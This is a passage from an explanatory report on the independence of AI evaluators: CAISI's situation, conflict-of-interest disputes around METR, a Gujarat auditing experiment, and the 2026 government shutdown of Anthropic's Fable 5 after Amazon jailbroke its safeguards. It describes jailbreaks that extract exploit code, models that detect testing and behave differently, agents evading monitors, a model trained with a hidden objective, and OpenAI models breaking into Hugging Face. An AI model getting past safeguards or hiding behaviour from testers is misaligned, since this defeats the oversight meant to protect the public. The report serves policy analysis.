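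Others told the Associated Press that working more closely with the president's staff could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. This is a serious argument, because a laboratory can be free to report what it likes when officials ignore it, and CAISI had little influence while it was distant from the White House. When the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models in June, Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the models could do, but the decision came out of a contest among the president's advisers. Transformer concluded that CAISI's tests had made little difference.

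UK AISI is also close to the prime minister. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 it appointed a former official of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, as interim director. But outsiders can still read some of its findings in developers' documents. If a prime minister pressured the institute, those findings might become noticeably milder, and someone could ask why. CAISI's staff now have a closer tie to the White House and no published findings, so nobody outside could notice such a change.

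### How the two offices compare

Published comparisons of CAISI's budget with UK AISI's differ mostly because they count different money. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure. Transformer also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings CAISI's money to about $15 million this year, and says that the British have almost six times as much. The first comparison implies a British budget of about $80 million, and the second a little under $90 million.

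UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff. As of July, the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities that the British had found and none from CAISI. Transformer takes this as a sign that UK AISI has been better at the work. That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. CAISI does some of its testing in classified settings, and a developer can't print a finding that is secret. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also pays for a good deal of AI safety work.)

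### 1953 and 2026

Astin's Bureau had several protections that CAISI lacks.

| Setting | National Bureau of Standards, 1953 | CAISI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | A founding law of its own, although the president could dismiss the director | No law of its own, and a place inside NIST |
| Leadership | A scientist who had worked there since 1930 | An acting head who also runs NIST |
| Public results | A printed circular, in circulation for about two years before the ban | Some evaluations published before June, and none since |
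| Outside scientific review | A Visiting Committee required by law, and a special Academy review | No comparable review made public |
| Congressional interest | Letters and hearings, mostly sympathetic to the seller | Budd's letter, questions about the missing reports, and bills to make the office permanent |
| Staff's bargaining power | About 400 threatened resignations, some from the missile programme | A small staff that has already lost people |

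When Sheaffer silenced the Bureau, everyone who followed the dispute already knew what it had found, so scientists had a particular result to defend and the Academy could check it against the data. CAISI's superiors, by contrast, stopped the reports before outsiders could see them. Outsiders don't know whether the unpublished evaluations are alarming, reassuring or dull, which makes it hard to organise a protest in their defence.

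Outsiders could also have repeated the battery tests with a few dozen batteries and some time. But few people can repeat CAISI's tests, because only the developers can supply an unreleased model with its safeguards removed.

But CAISI has supporters in Congress whom Astin lacked. Most of the politicians who contacted the Bureau in 1951 wanted it to make an exception for Ritchie's product, while Budd wants CAISI to publish more. OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, also called for a stronger CAISI shortly before the halt. The Bureau's critics in the 1950s suspected it of being too close to the big battery manufacturers, and people who distrust OpenAI may take its support for CAISI as a sign of the same problem.

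### Bills to write CAISI into law

Members of Congress have drafted two bills that would give CAISI a legal basis. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee worked on in late June, would write CAISI's current duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most House budget rules allowed. It would also order a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and whether it needs more authority.

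The more ambitious Great American AI Act, drafted by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would authorise $100 million for CAISI, slightly more than UK AISI now seems to get. It would move the office out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license the private organisations that audit AI models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. As of July, Obernolte and Trahan had not introduced the bill and were trying to pass parts of it separately. Most Democrats objected to a section that would override state AI laws.

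Either bill would make CAISI harder to abolish, because a president could no longer close it or give its duties to another agency by order alone. That security might also help it recruit staff. But an authorisation does not provide money, because Congress has to approve spending separately.

A law that only made CAISI permanent would not have prevented most of what happened in 2026. The Bureau had a founding law, but Weeks still forced out its director and withheld its circular. Transformer mentions no provision in either bill that would require CAISI to publish its findings, protect its director from dismissal or make developers submit their models.

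Congress would probably have trouble protecting the director because the Supreme Court has recently widened the president's power to remove officials, which has already affected the members of the Election Assistance Commission. A law requiring CAISI to publish a summary of each evaluation within a fixed time looks more promising. Security officials could remove dangerous details, and an outside scientific committee with clearance could see the full version and say publicly whether the summary was fair. Officials could still break the law and withhold a result, but the missed deadline would alert people who otherwise wouldn't know the result existed.

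Some lawmakers would rather move CAISI to the Energy, State or War Department. One argument is that the Commerce Department exists to promote business, which can conflict with reporting that a company's product is dangerous. Weeks's defence of Ritchie is an example of that conflict. The War Department would have less reason to protect a company's sales, but its testers would work for officials who are much more used to keeping results secret.

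## Are private evaluators independent enough? The dispute over METR

The Commerce Secretary cannot dismiss the head of a private evaluator or suppress its reports. But a private evaluator needs money, staff and access to unreleased models, and whoever supplies these may gain influence over its results. In September 2026, critics made this argument against METR.

That month Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He named METR as an example and compared the arrangement to having supervisors work inside banks. He wrote that Anthropic would start without waiting for its competitors.

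On 14 September Bass (2026), a commentator on X, called for a congressional investigation and wrote that the evaluator was "on Anthropic's payroll". *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), in the conservative Washington Examiner, made a similar charge against organisations that warn about AI. Officials were meanwhile attacking effective altruism, the movement that has paid for much AI safety work. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Curi reported that by 18 September some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the top companies.

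The White House wanted the industry to police itself instead. This is an odd solution, because anyone who thinks METR is too close to Anthropic should worry even more about Anthropic's own staff. In the officials' defence, readers know when a company is reporting on itself, but they could give METR's reports too much weight if they wrongly believe METR is independent.

Some of the best criticism came from outside the administration's campaign. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered "No". *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticised evaluators for sharing funders and staff, and dismissed predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims".

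### Donors with a stake in Anthropic

Bass's main charge concerns Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic. According to Bass, Moskovitz put his Anthropic shares into the Good Ventures Foundation, where their value grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. Bass calls the foundation the "overwhelming funder" of a network that includes METR, and concludes that METR cannot afford to see Anthropic fail.

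METR's published donor list does not include Moskovitz, Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, which advises Good Ventures on its grants. METR thanks the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, UK AISI and about a dozen others. It says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. METR does not seem short of money. Late in 2025, its *Progress Report* (2025) suggested that each of its three main programmes could use about $5 million in the following year. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

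The list does not settle the matter, because it ends with "many others" and gives no amounts. Gyges also found indirect funding links between Coefficient Giving and METR. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. It also funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that recently gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the donors always meant the money for METR but admits there is no proof. If the whole $10 million counts towards the $71 million, it makes up about 14% of the total.

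The names of funders that METR does publish support a broader version of the charge. Among them are Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose largest backer is Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, and Schmidt also invested in it. So some of METR's money comes through people who have invested in Anthropic, whether or not they still own the shares.

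It is less clear that their shares would influence METR's findings. Suppose a friendly report raised Anthropic's value by 1%, which would add $77 million to a stake of $7.7 billion. If the foundation gave away 5% of that gain each year and 1% of the grants reached METR, METR would receive

$77,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = $38,500

a year. Losing a single $10 million grant would cost METR as much as 260 years of such gains. A donor who can walk away therefore has far more influence than a rising share price does, and that would be true of a donor who owned no shares at all. If METR published how much each donor gives, outsiders could see which of them it could afford to annoy.

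METR also accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers. Developers charge for the use of their models by the token, so Gyges counts the free tokens as payment in kind, worth millions of dollars. This is partly unfair, because METR can hardly test a model without running it, and a restaurant inspector doesn't pay for the food. But METR also uses the tokens for its general research and engineering, and tokens for that work are closer to a gift. It could probably buy those with some of its $71 million, or at least publish what they are worth.

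### Spouses, friends and former colleagues

METR investigated the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That reasonably answers the charge that he owed OpenAI a duty during the investigation, but it does not address whether he and OpenAI were already discussing the appointment. The marriage weakens the theory that METR belongs to Anthropic, since Christiano sits on the board of the foundation of OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor.

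METR also has ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR thanked him in some of its early work, and several of METR's prominent employees used to work at Coefficient Giving. METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw.

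Staff also move between the companies and METR. Curi mentions an Anthropic employee who had recently left for METR. Tom Cunningham, an economist, came to METR from OpenAI and then worked on a METR report that assessed OpenAI, among others. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) found no mention of Cunningham's old job in that report's conflict-of-interest checklist. It also found that an evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic had been talking to Anthropic about a job.

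The most serious of these cases are those in which evaluators discussed jobs with the companies. A former employee may feel loyal to an old employer or may have left in anger, so it is hard to guess which way they are biased. Someone who hopes to be hired has a clear reason not to offend the company. Companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that former employees understand the models best. Those are good reasons to hire former employees as evaluators, but they hardly justify letting them assess a company while negotiating with it for a job.

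Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR promises to reduce conflicts where possible and to disclose the rest in its reports. Bak-Coleman's evidence for the job talks comes from the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR was open about at least that conflict. But a reader who learns that an evaluator was negotiating with Anthropic still can't tell how much harsher the report would otherwise have been. METR could have removed that doubt by taking the person off the assessment.

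### Political views and a shared outlook

The Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against internet censorship, objects to METR's politics. Its *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) calls METR Anthropic's favourite evaluator and criticises METR's chief executive for arguing for open borders. Effective altruists do lean left (70% did in a 2024 survey that Forlini cites), but someone's opinion of immigration has no obvious bearing on whether an AI agent can evade its monitors.

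Evaluators' opinions about AI are more relevant, because they can affect how evaluators interpret a test. Suppose an agent deletes a log file after finishing a task. An evaluator who expects AI systems to deceive people may call this concealment, while one who considers such fears silly may call it tidying up. Both could be honest and have no financial or family ties to the developer. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers who worry about an ideological "monoculture", because evaluators and developers' staff often share friends and a school of thought about AI's dangers.

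A shared outlook needs a different remedy from financial dependence. METR can return a payment or recuse an employee whose spouse works at the company being evaluated. It can't practically recuse everyone who thinks AI is dangerous, since that belief is why many of them took the job. Disclosure also does little good, because METR already says on its website that humanity could lose control of AI.

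The charges also imply opposite errors. An evaluator who depended on Anthropic's success would tend to play down the dangers of its models, while one who expected catastrophe would tend to play them up. Bass combines the charges by arguing that alarm serves Anthropic because it creates hype and demand for regulation. On this theory, METR is protecting Anthropic if its report is reassuring and advertising for Anthropic if its report is alarming. No result could count in METR's favour, so the theory cannot help anyone judge a particular report.

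### METR's record and its limits

METR has published criticism of both Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator on a company's payroll would have less reason to do that, so the criticism is evidence against the simplest charge, that METR works for the companies it evaluates. It is weaker evidence against a subtle bias, because an evaluator can criticise small things and go easy on large ones. To check for that, outsiders would need to know what METR saw and left out of its reports.

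Private evaluators often can't be fully independent, because developers control part of the evidence. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). It wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which confidential evidence could appear in the public version but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR could therefore publish a conclusion that a company disliked, but perhaps without the evidence needed to convince a sceptic.

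Anthropic's newer arrangement is similar. On 15 October, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto the conclusions of the six METR employees on its premises. But it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Some power of this kind is reasonable, but it would be easier to trust if somebody other than Anthropic decided what was too sensitive.

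METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy for information about its funding, its relationships with developers and unreleased models. At the strictest level, the researchers involved refer to a model only by a codename. These precautions make developers more willing to share information but make it harder for outsiders to check METR's ties.

Anthropic can also end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. Gyges therefore calls Amodei's comparison a "malicious lie". That goes too far, since Amodei wrote only that embedding had a precedent in banking, and he has separately asked Congress for mandatory testing. But Gyges is right that METR lacks power. METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an early statement by METR, described its work with developers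 as informal pilots and said it did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments on access.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experiment on how to pay testers comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit. Most of these plants chose and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator.

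The system had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certificate for a false report. But auditors and people at the plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than it usually cost to take the readings, and some auditors had evidently not taken them.

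In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe how they changed these arrangements for two years with the regulator's help. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose half of the plants in each region for new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
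2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency returned unannounced to a random 20% of the sites, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
4. From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the agency's.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as meeting the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Under the new rules, the share of false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants then cut their pollution, presumably because they realised that the regulator would now receive accurate readings. The average cut was 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

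Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed, though other evidence in their data suggests that paying for accuracy helped.

### From smokestacks to AI models

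The findings about fees apply more to other evaluators than to METR, which doesn't charge the companies. Apollo Research does, and its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay. Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic conceded when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better, as *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out. The two companies had already announced a large commercial partnership in December 2025. Judged by money alone, METR is more independent than Accenture.

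Random assignment matters even when evaluators take no money, because a company can get a lenient report by choosing its evaluator well. Suppose five honest evaluators would give different estimates of a model's danger, normally distributed around the truth. The lowest of the five will on average fall about 1.2 standard deviations below the truth. A company that could guess which evaluator would give the lowest estimate, and invited only that one, would get a falsely reassuring report from an honest evaluator. The bias shrinks if the company guesses badly, and it disappears if somebody else picks at random.

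But Gujarat had many audit firms to choose from, and AI has few evaluators. If only three organisations can assess an unreleased frontier model, a random draw gives a company a one in three chance of getting its favourite. The three may also share the outlook that critics object to, in which case the draw would change very little.

Re-measurement is the hardest part of emissions inspection to copy in AI testing. A second inspector can measure the same chimney, but no instrument measures how dangerous a model is. Two competent teams may get different answers because one was better at drawing out what the model could do, or because the model detected that it was being tested and behaved differently, so a disagreement would not show that either team had cheated.

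There are partial substitutes. A second team could repeat an assessment on the same version of the model with the same access. In Gujarat a 20% chance of a check was enough, since each auditor took many readings. METR lists only eight assessments of Anthropic or OpenAI between March and early November 2026, six of them about Anthropic. With a 20% chance for each, there would be a 17% chance that nobody rechecked any of them:

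0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17

With so few assessments, it would make more sense to repeat every important one.

Another substitute is to plant a known fault and see which evaluators find it. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper that recommends a very similar test, in which an employer secretly changes the conditions and checks whether the inspector reports the change. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it. Three teams found the objective, while the fourth, which had only an ordinary customer's access, did not. Such a test checks an evaluator's findings against a known answer, whatever the evaluator believes about AI, but it shows only that the evaluator can find the kinds of faults that someone thought to plant.

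### Which remedy for which charge

The most developed rules for evaluators are in AEF-1, a standard and checklist published in December 2025 by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. The nonprofit evaluator Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. METR's staff helped write the standard, so the evaluators have partly set their own rules. Other proposals would change who chooses the evaluators, who pays them or who works alongside them.

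| Remedy | Charge it would answer | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1, with its gaps closed | Donors' stakes, family ties and job moves | Shared outlook, and developers' control over access |
| Assignment by a public body | Developers picking a friendly evaluator or dropping a critical one | Political pressure on the public body |
| Pooled funding | Dependence on company fees, free tokens or a few donors | Friendships and shared outlook |
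| Panels that include sceptics | Shared outlook | Money, and developers' control over access |

AEF-1 requires that the developer did not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and that the evaluator disclosed its potential conflicts. Bak-Coleman thinks it has many gaps. Its checklist includes a question about whether staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor, so an evaluator who left one of those companies last month, or has a job offer from one, can truthfully answer no. No specific question would reveal that an evaluator's sister runs the company. Evaluators also don't have to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies, the conflict Bass complained about.

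Most of these gaps would be easy to close. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months, and AEF-1 could do the same. The American Heart Association lets experts with ties to a competing product join a discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. Evaluators could likewise let a former OpenAI employee explain how OpenAI's systems work but keep that person out of the final judgement. Stricter rules would make evaluations harder to staff, since an organisation of 35 people can't spare many of them.

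Disclosure does not remove evaluators' need to stay on good terms with developers. Having a public body assign evaluators would, because the developer would have to admit whichever one was chosen, but it would be hard to find a body that both parties trust. Officials who post "Americanism, not effective altruism" might strike METR off the list. A random draw among all organisations that met published criteria would leave officials less room for favouritism, especially if they had to give written reasons for excluding anyone. Kalkar and colleagues would also have an arbitrator decide disputes over access, and would let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a developer could no longer gain a pass by withholding information.

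Pooled funding would copy Gujarat's central pool. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. The forum is the developers' association, so somebody else would have to decide who received the grants. Developers could afford the payments. A levy of 0.1% on developers with combined revenue of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year, more than the commitments METR raised in its record six months. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of such a fund to pay for second opinions from evaluators who had no part in the original assessment. This is probably the closest AI will come to Gujarat's return visits.

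None of these changes would satisfy someone who thinks that all the qualified evaluators are doomers. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026, asks developers to bring in several organisations with differing viewpoints and to let them publish their disagreements. One former Trump adviser wanted the programmer John Carmack to step in. A respected engineer from outside the safety movement could be useful on a panel, but one person could not do the work of a testing team.

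Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* warns against pursuing "a perfectly balanced nose count". Forum AI sells evaluations by experts it picks, so it has an interest in staying free to choose them, but the warning is sound. A panel with three believers in AI catastrophe and three people who find the idea absurd might only vote three to three. Its members would do better to agree before the test on what counts as deliberate concealment and what counts as tidying up. Afterwards, those who still disagreed could publish a signed dissent. If a known sceptic and a METR researcher both signed an alarming finding under those conditions, opponents would find it much harder to blame the finding on effective altruism.

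## Can a test supplied by a rival be trusted? The 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models

METR is much smaller than the companies whose models it evaluates. Apart from a model's own developer, the people best able to find its faults often work for a competitor, which gives them a commercial reason to look hard. In June 2026 Amazon's researchers found a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. The model was offline for everyone a day after Amazon reported this to the Trump administration.

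Amazon sells its own AI models, but it has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing. Trouble at Anthropic could help Amazon sell its own models while reducing the value of its investment.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. According to a source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and officials had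 not objected.

On Thursday evening Amazon reported that its researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the first official to hear of it, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*. At least five other companies, which Axios did not name, called senior officials that night or the next morning.

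It is unclear whose idea the test was. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and gave no further explanation. The accounts could both be true if officials spent the morning asking and then set a deadline. But a source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that nobody had mentioned a national security threat before, which is hard to reconcile with hours of urgent talks.

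Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then telephoned Dario Amodei at Trump's direction. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred every foreign national from using either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone. A US official told Axios that Amodei called back after realising the letter would take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

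### A serious fault or a narrow one

*US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that David Sacks gave the administration's side on X the next day. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way through the guardrails that separate Fable from the hacking abilities of Mythos, and that officials had asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model. When Amodei refused, Sacks said, the administration "reluctantly" issued the order. He argued that Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, so it could hardly dismiss a way to use that weapon as minor. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic was "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by moving to fix the problem or pausing access.

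This argument is stronger than it looks given the scale of the order. Fable's safeguards were the main barrier between the public and an exceptionally capable hacking tool, and officials could not quickly tell whether a small weakness in them would lead to a larger one. An attacker who learns a working method can use it within hours.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that Friday, the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order, and it said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it had seen were minor, previously known, and possible to find with other public models. Testers, including the US government and UK AISI, had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak,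 one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic had said at the launch that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable. It argued that if one of those justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything.

Amodei had called for mandatory government testing that week, and Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models. But it objected that officials had blocked two of its models without a transparent legal process or established technical facts.

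The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic measured what the flaw had let through, while officials worried about the flaw itself. The evidence favours Anthropic on the first question. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company later tried the same tasks on older and weaker models, every model it tested could produce the one exploit demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Katie Moussouris, a security expert with whom Anthropic had shared Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Other cybersecurity experts wrote in an open letter that leading models from other companies had the same issue.

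A more skilled attacker might still have used the same opening to get more. But the officials' explanation doesn't account for why the order also covered Mythos 5. Its users were already allowed to work without most of Fable's safeguards, so a way around those safeguards was no reason to take Mythos away from them. Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, which would be a reason, but it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter in their conversations about the jailbreak.

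Some people suspected the order was revenge. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year after the company refused its contract terms, and the two were still in court. Sacks denied any connection. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, wrote on X that he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular" or extreme caution about national security. OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, also had a model on hold by the time the dispute ended, GPT-5.6, and was discussing its release with officials every day, which is some evidence that the motive was caution.

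### What an agreed procedure would have fixed

Before 9 June, nobody had decided how bad a jailbreak must be to justify a recall. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria, and the public evidence about Amazon's finding covers only some of them.

| Criterion | What it measures | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Little or nothing, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
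| Breadth | How many kinds of attack it helps with | Narrow, according to Anthropic |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack | No agreed public assessment |
| Discoverability | How easily other people could obtain the technique | Disputed, given the suspicion about a China-linked group |

With a scale like this, both sides would have had to argue about the same thing. It still needs a rule for what happens at each score, and people other than the developers should have a say in it. The first criterion compares a jailbreak with tools that are already available, so the same jailbreak will score lower every time a company releases a stronger model. After a few years, a capability that would alarm everyone today could count as no gain.

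The second thing to settle beforehand is who repeats the test. A tester with no stake in the result could have tried Amazon's examples on Fable and several older models. This could have been quick, because Anthropic was already citing results from other models on the evening of the order. UK AISI would have been a natural choice because it had worked on Fable's safeguards before the launch. But most of its staff are foreign nationals, whom the order would have barred from the model.

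A procedure would also set a deadline for responding, which should depend on the severity score. Ninety minutes is enough time to switch off a model but far too little to investigate a fault. Three days might be enough to investigate, but waiting that long would be reckless if criminals were already using the method against a power grid. The developer could block the disputed behaviour in the meantime. Fable already had a way to do this, by passing blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

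Lutnick's order had none of these features. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that he probably relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs an export licence. Officials have often used such letters to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Officials did not publish the letter to Anthropic or state what the company had to do to get the order lifted.

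Export controls also fit the problem badly. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a frontier model usually stays on servers in the United States, and only access to it crosses the border. An order about foreigners was therefore an indirect way to deal with a faulty safeguard, and it took the model away from American hospitals as well as hackers.

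### How the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. They wanted to show they had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA decided the first changes were not good enough, according to the US official who spoke to Axios. Anthropic then made further fixes. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June, 18 days after the order, the government lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day.

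The main technical change was a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government computing power, staff to help with the testing, and earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

The tests evidently mattered, because officials would have had little reason to send the engineers back for more work if they had only wanted Anthropic to submit. Sacks had also said on the second day that the administration wanted to lift the order once Anthropic patched the fault, and that is roughly what happened.

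But personal influence decided when the tests began and what was at stake. An ordinary security researcher who found the same fault could not have reached the Treasury Secretary the same evening. Trump directed the call that preceded the order, and the heads of several agencies had to approve lifting it. The US official told Axios that Anthropic "eventually understood" that it needed to be on the government's side, which has no bearing on whether a classifier works. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, became more involved partly because he could go through the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists, but he also spoke several times with Lutnick and with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome "a fragile truce", which is the language of a conflict rather than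 a safety inspection.

Outsiders can't precisely weigh the two influences, because nobody published the government's tests. An anonymous US official disclosed that CAISI had rejected the first fixes, while Anthropic disclosed that CAISI had praised the safeguards. Both accounts could be true if the system was strong but had one weak spot.

### Treating a rival's finding as a lead

A rival knows where models tend to fail and benefits from finding a failure, but it also benefits from making a small failure sound serious. Suppose a model has 100 suspected faults, of which 20 are serious. If a rival reports 18 of the 20 serious faults but also describes 40 of the 80 minor ones as serious, only 18 of its 58 reports, or 31%, are correct.

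Now a neutral tester checks all 58. If it confirms 90% of the serious faults and wrongly confirms 10% of the minor ones, about 20 reports survive, and 80% of them are correct:

(18 × 0.9) / (18 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.1) ≈ 0.80

After the rival had done most of the searching, the neutral tester removed most of the exaggeration. This suggests that in such cases a government should treat a rival's finding as a lead and act on it only after a neutral tester has reproduced it. The government would still need the power to order a short pause in an emergency.

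Amazon's report shows that the rule needs more detail. Nobody denied that the researchers had got the answers they described. The dispute was over the claim that those answers were dangerous, which a tester could not have settled by merely repeating the researchers' work. To reproduce that claim, the tester would also have to run the same tasks on other models and score the difference.

Amazon's motive was also less obvious than a pure competitor's, because it was an investor in Anthropic. An investor that reports a fault against its own financial interest deserves somewhat more trust, just as a partisan recount is more believable when it favours the other side. The calls from at least five other companies are weaker evidence than they seem, because those companies may share a competitor's motive or may all have been repeating what they had heard of Amazon's report.

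CAISI was also not a fully neutral tester in June, because its staff would have had to tell Lutnick, the head of their own department, that he had overreacted.

### When the government tests a foreign rival

The previous autumn, CAISI had tested models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. CAISI sells no models, but Trump's AI Action Plan required it to evaluate Chinese ones, and its superiors clearly wanted the Americans to win. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

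CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic) on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. It ran DeepSeek's published models on its own equipment instead of using the company's service, according to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The main results were:

- The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
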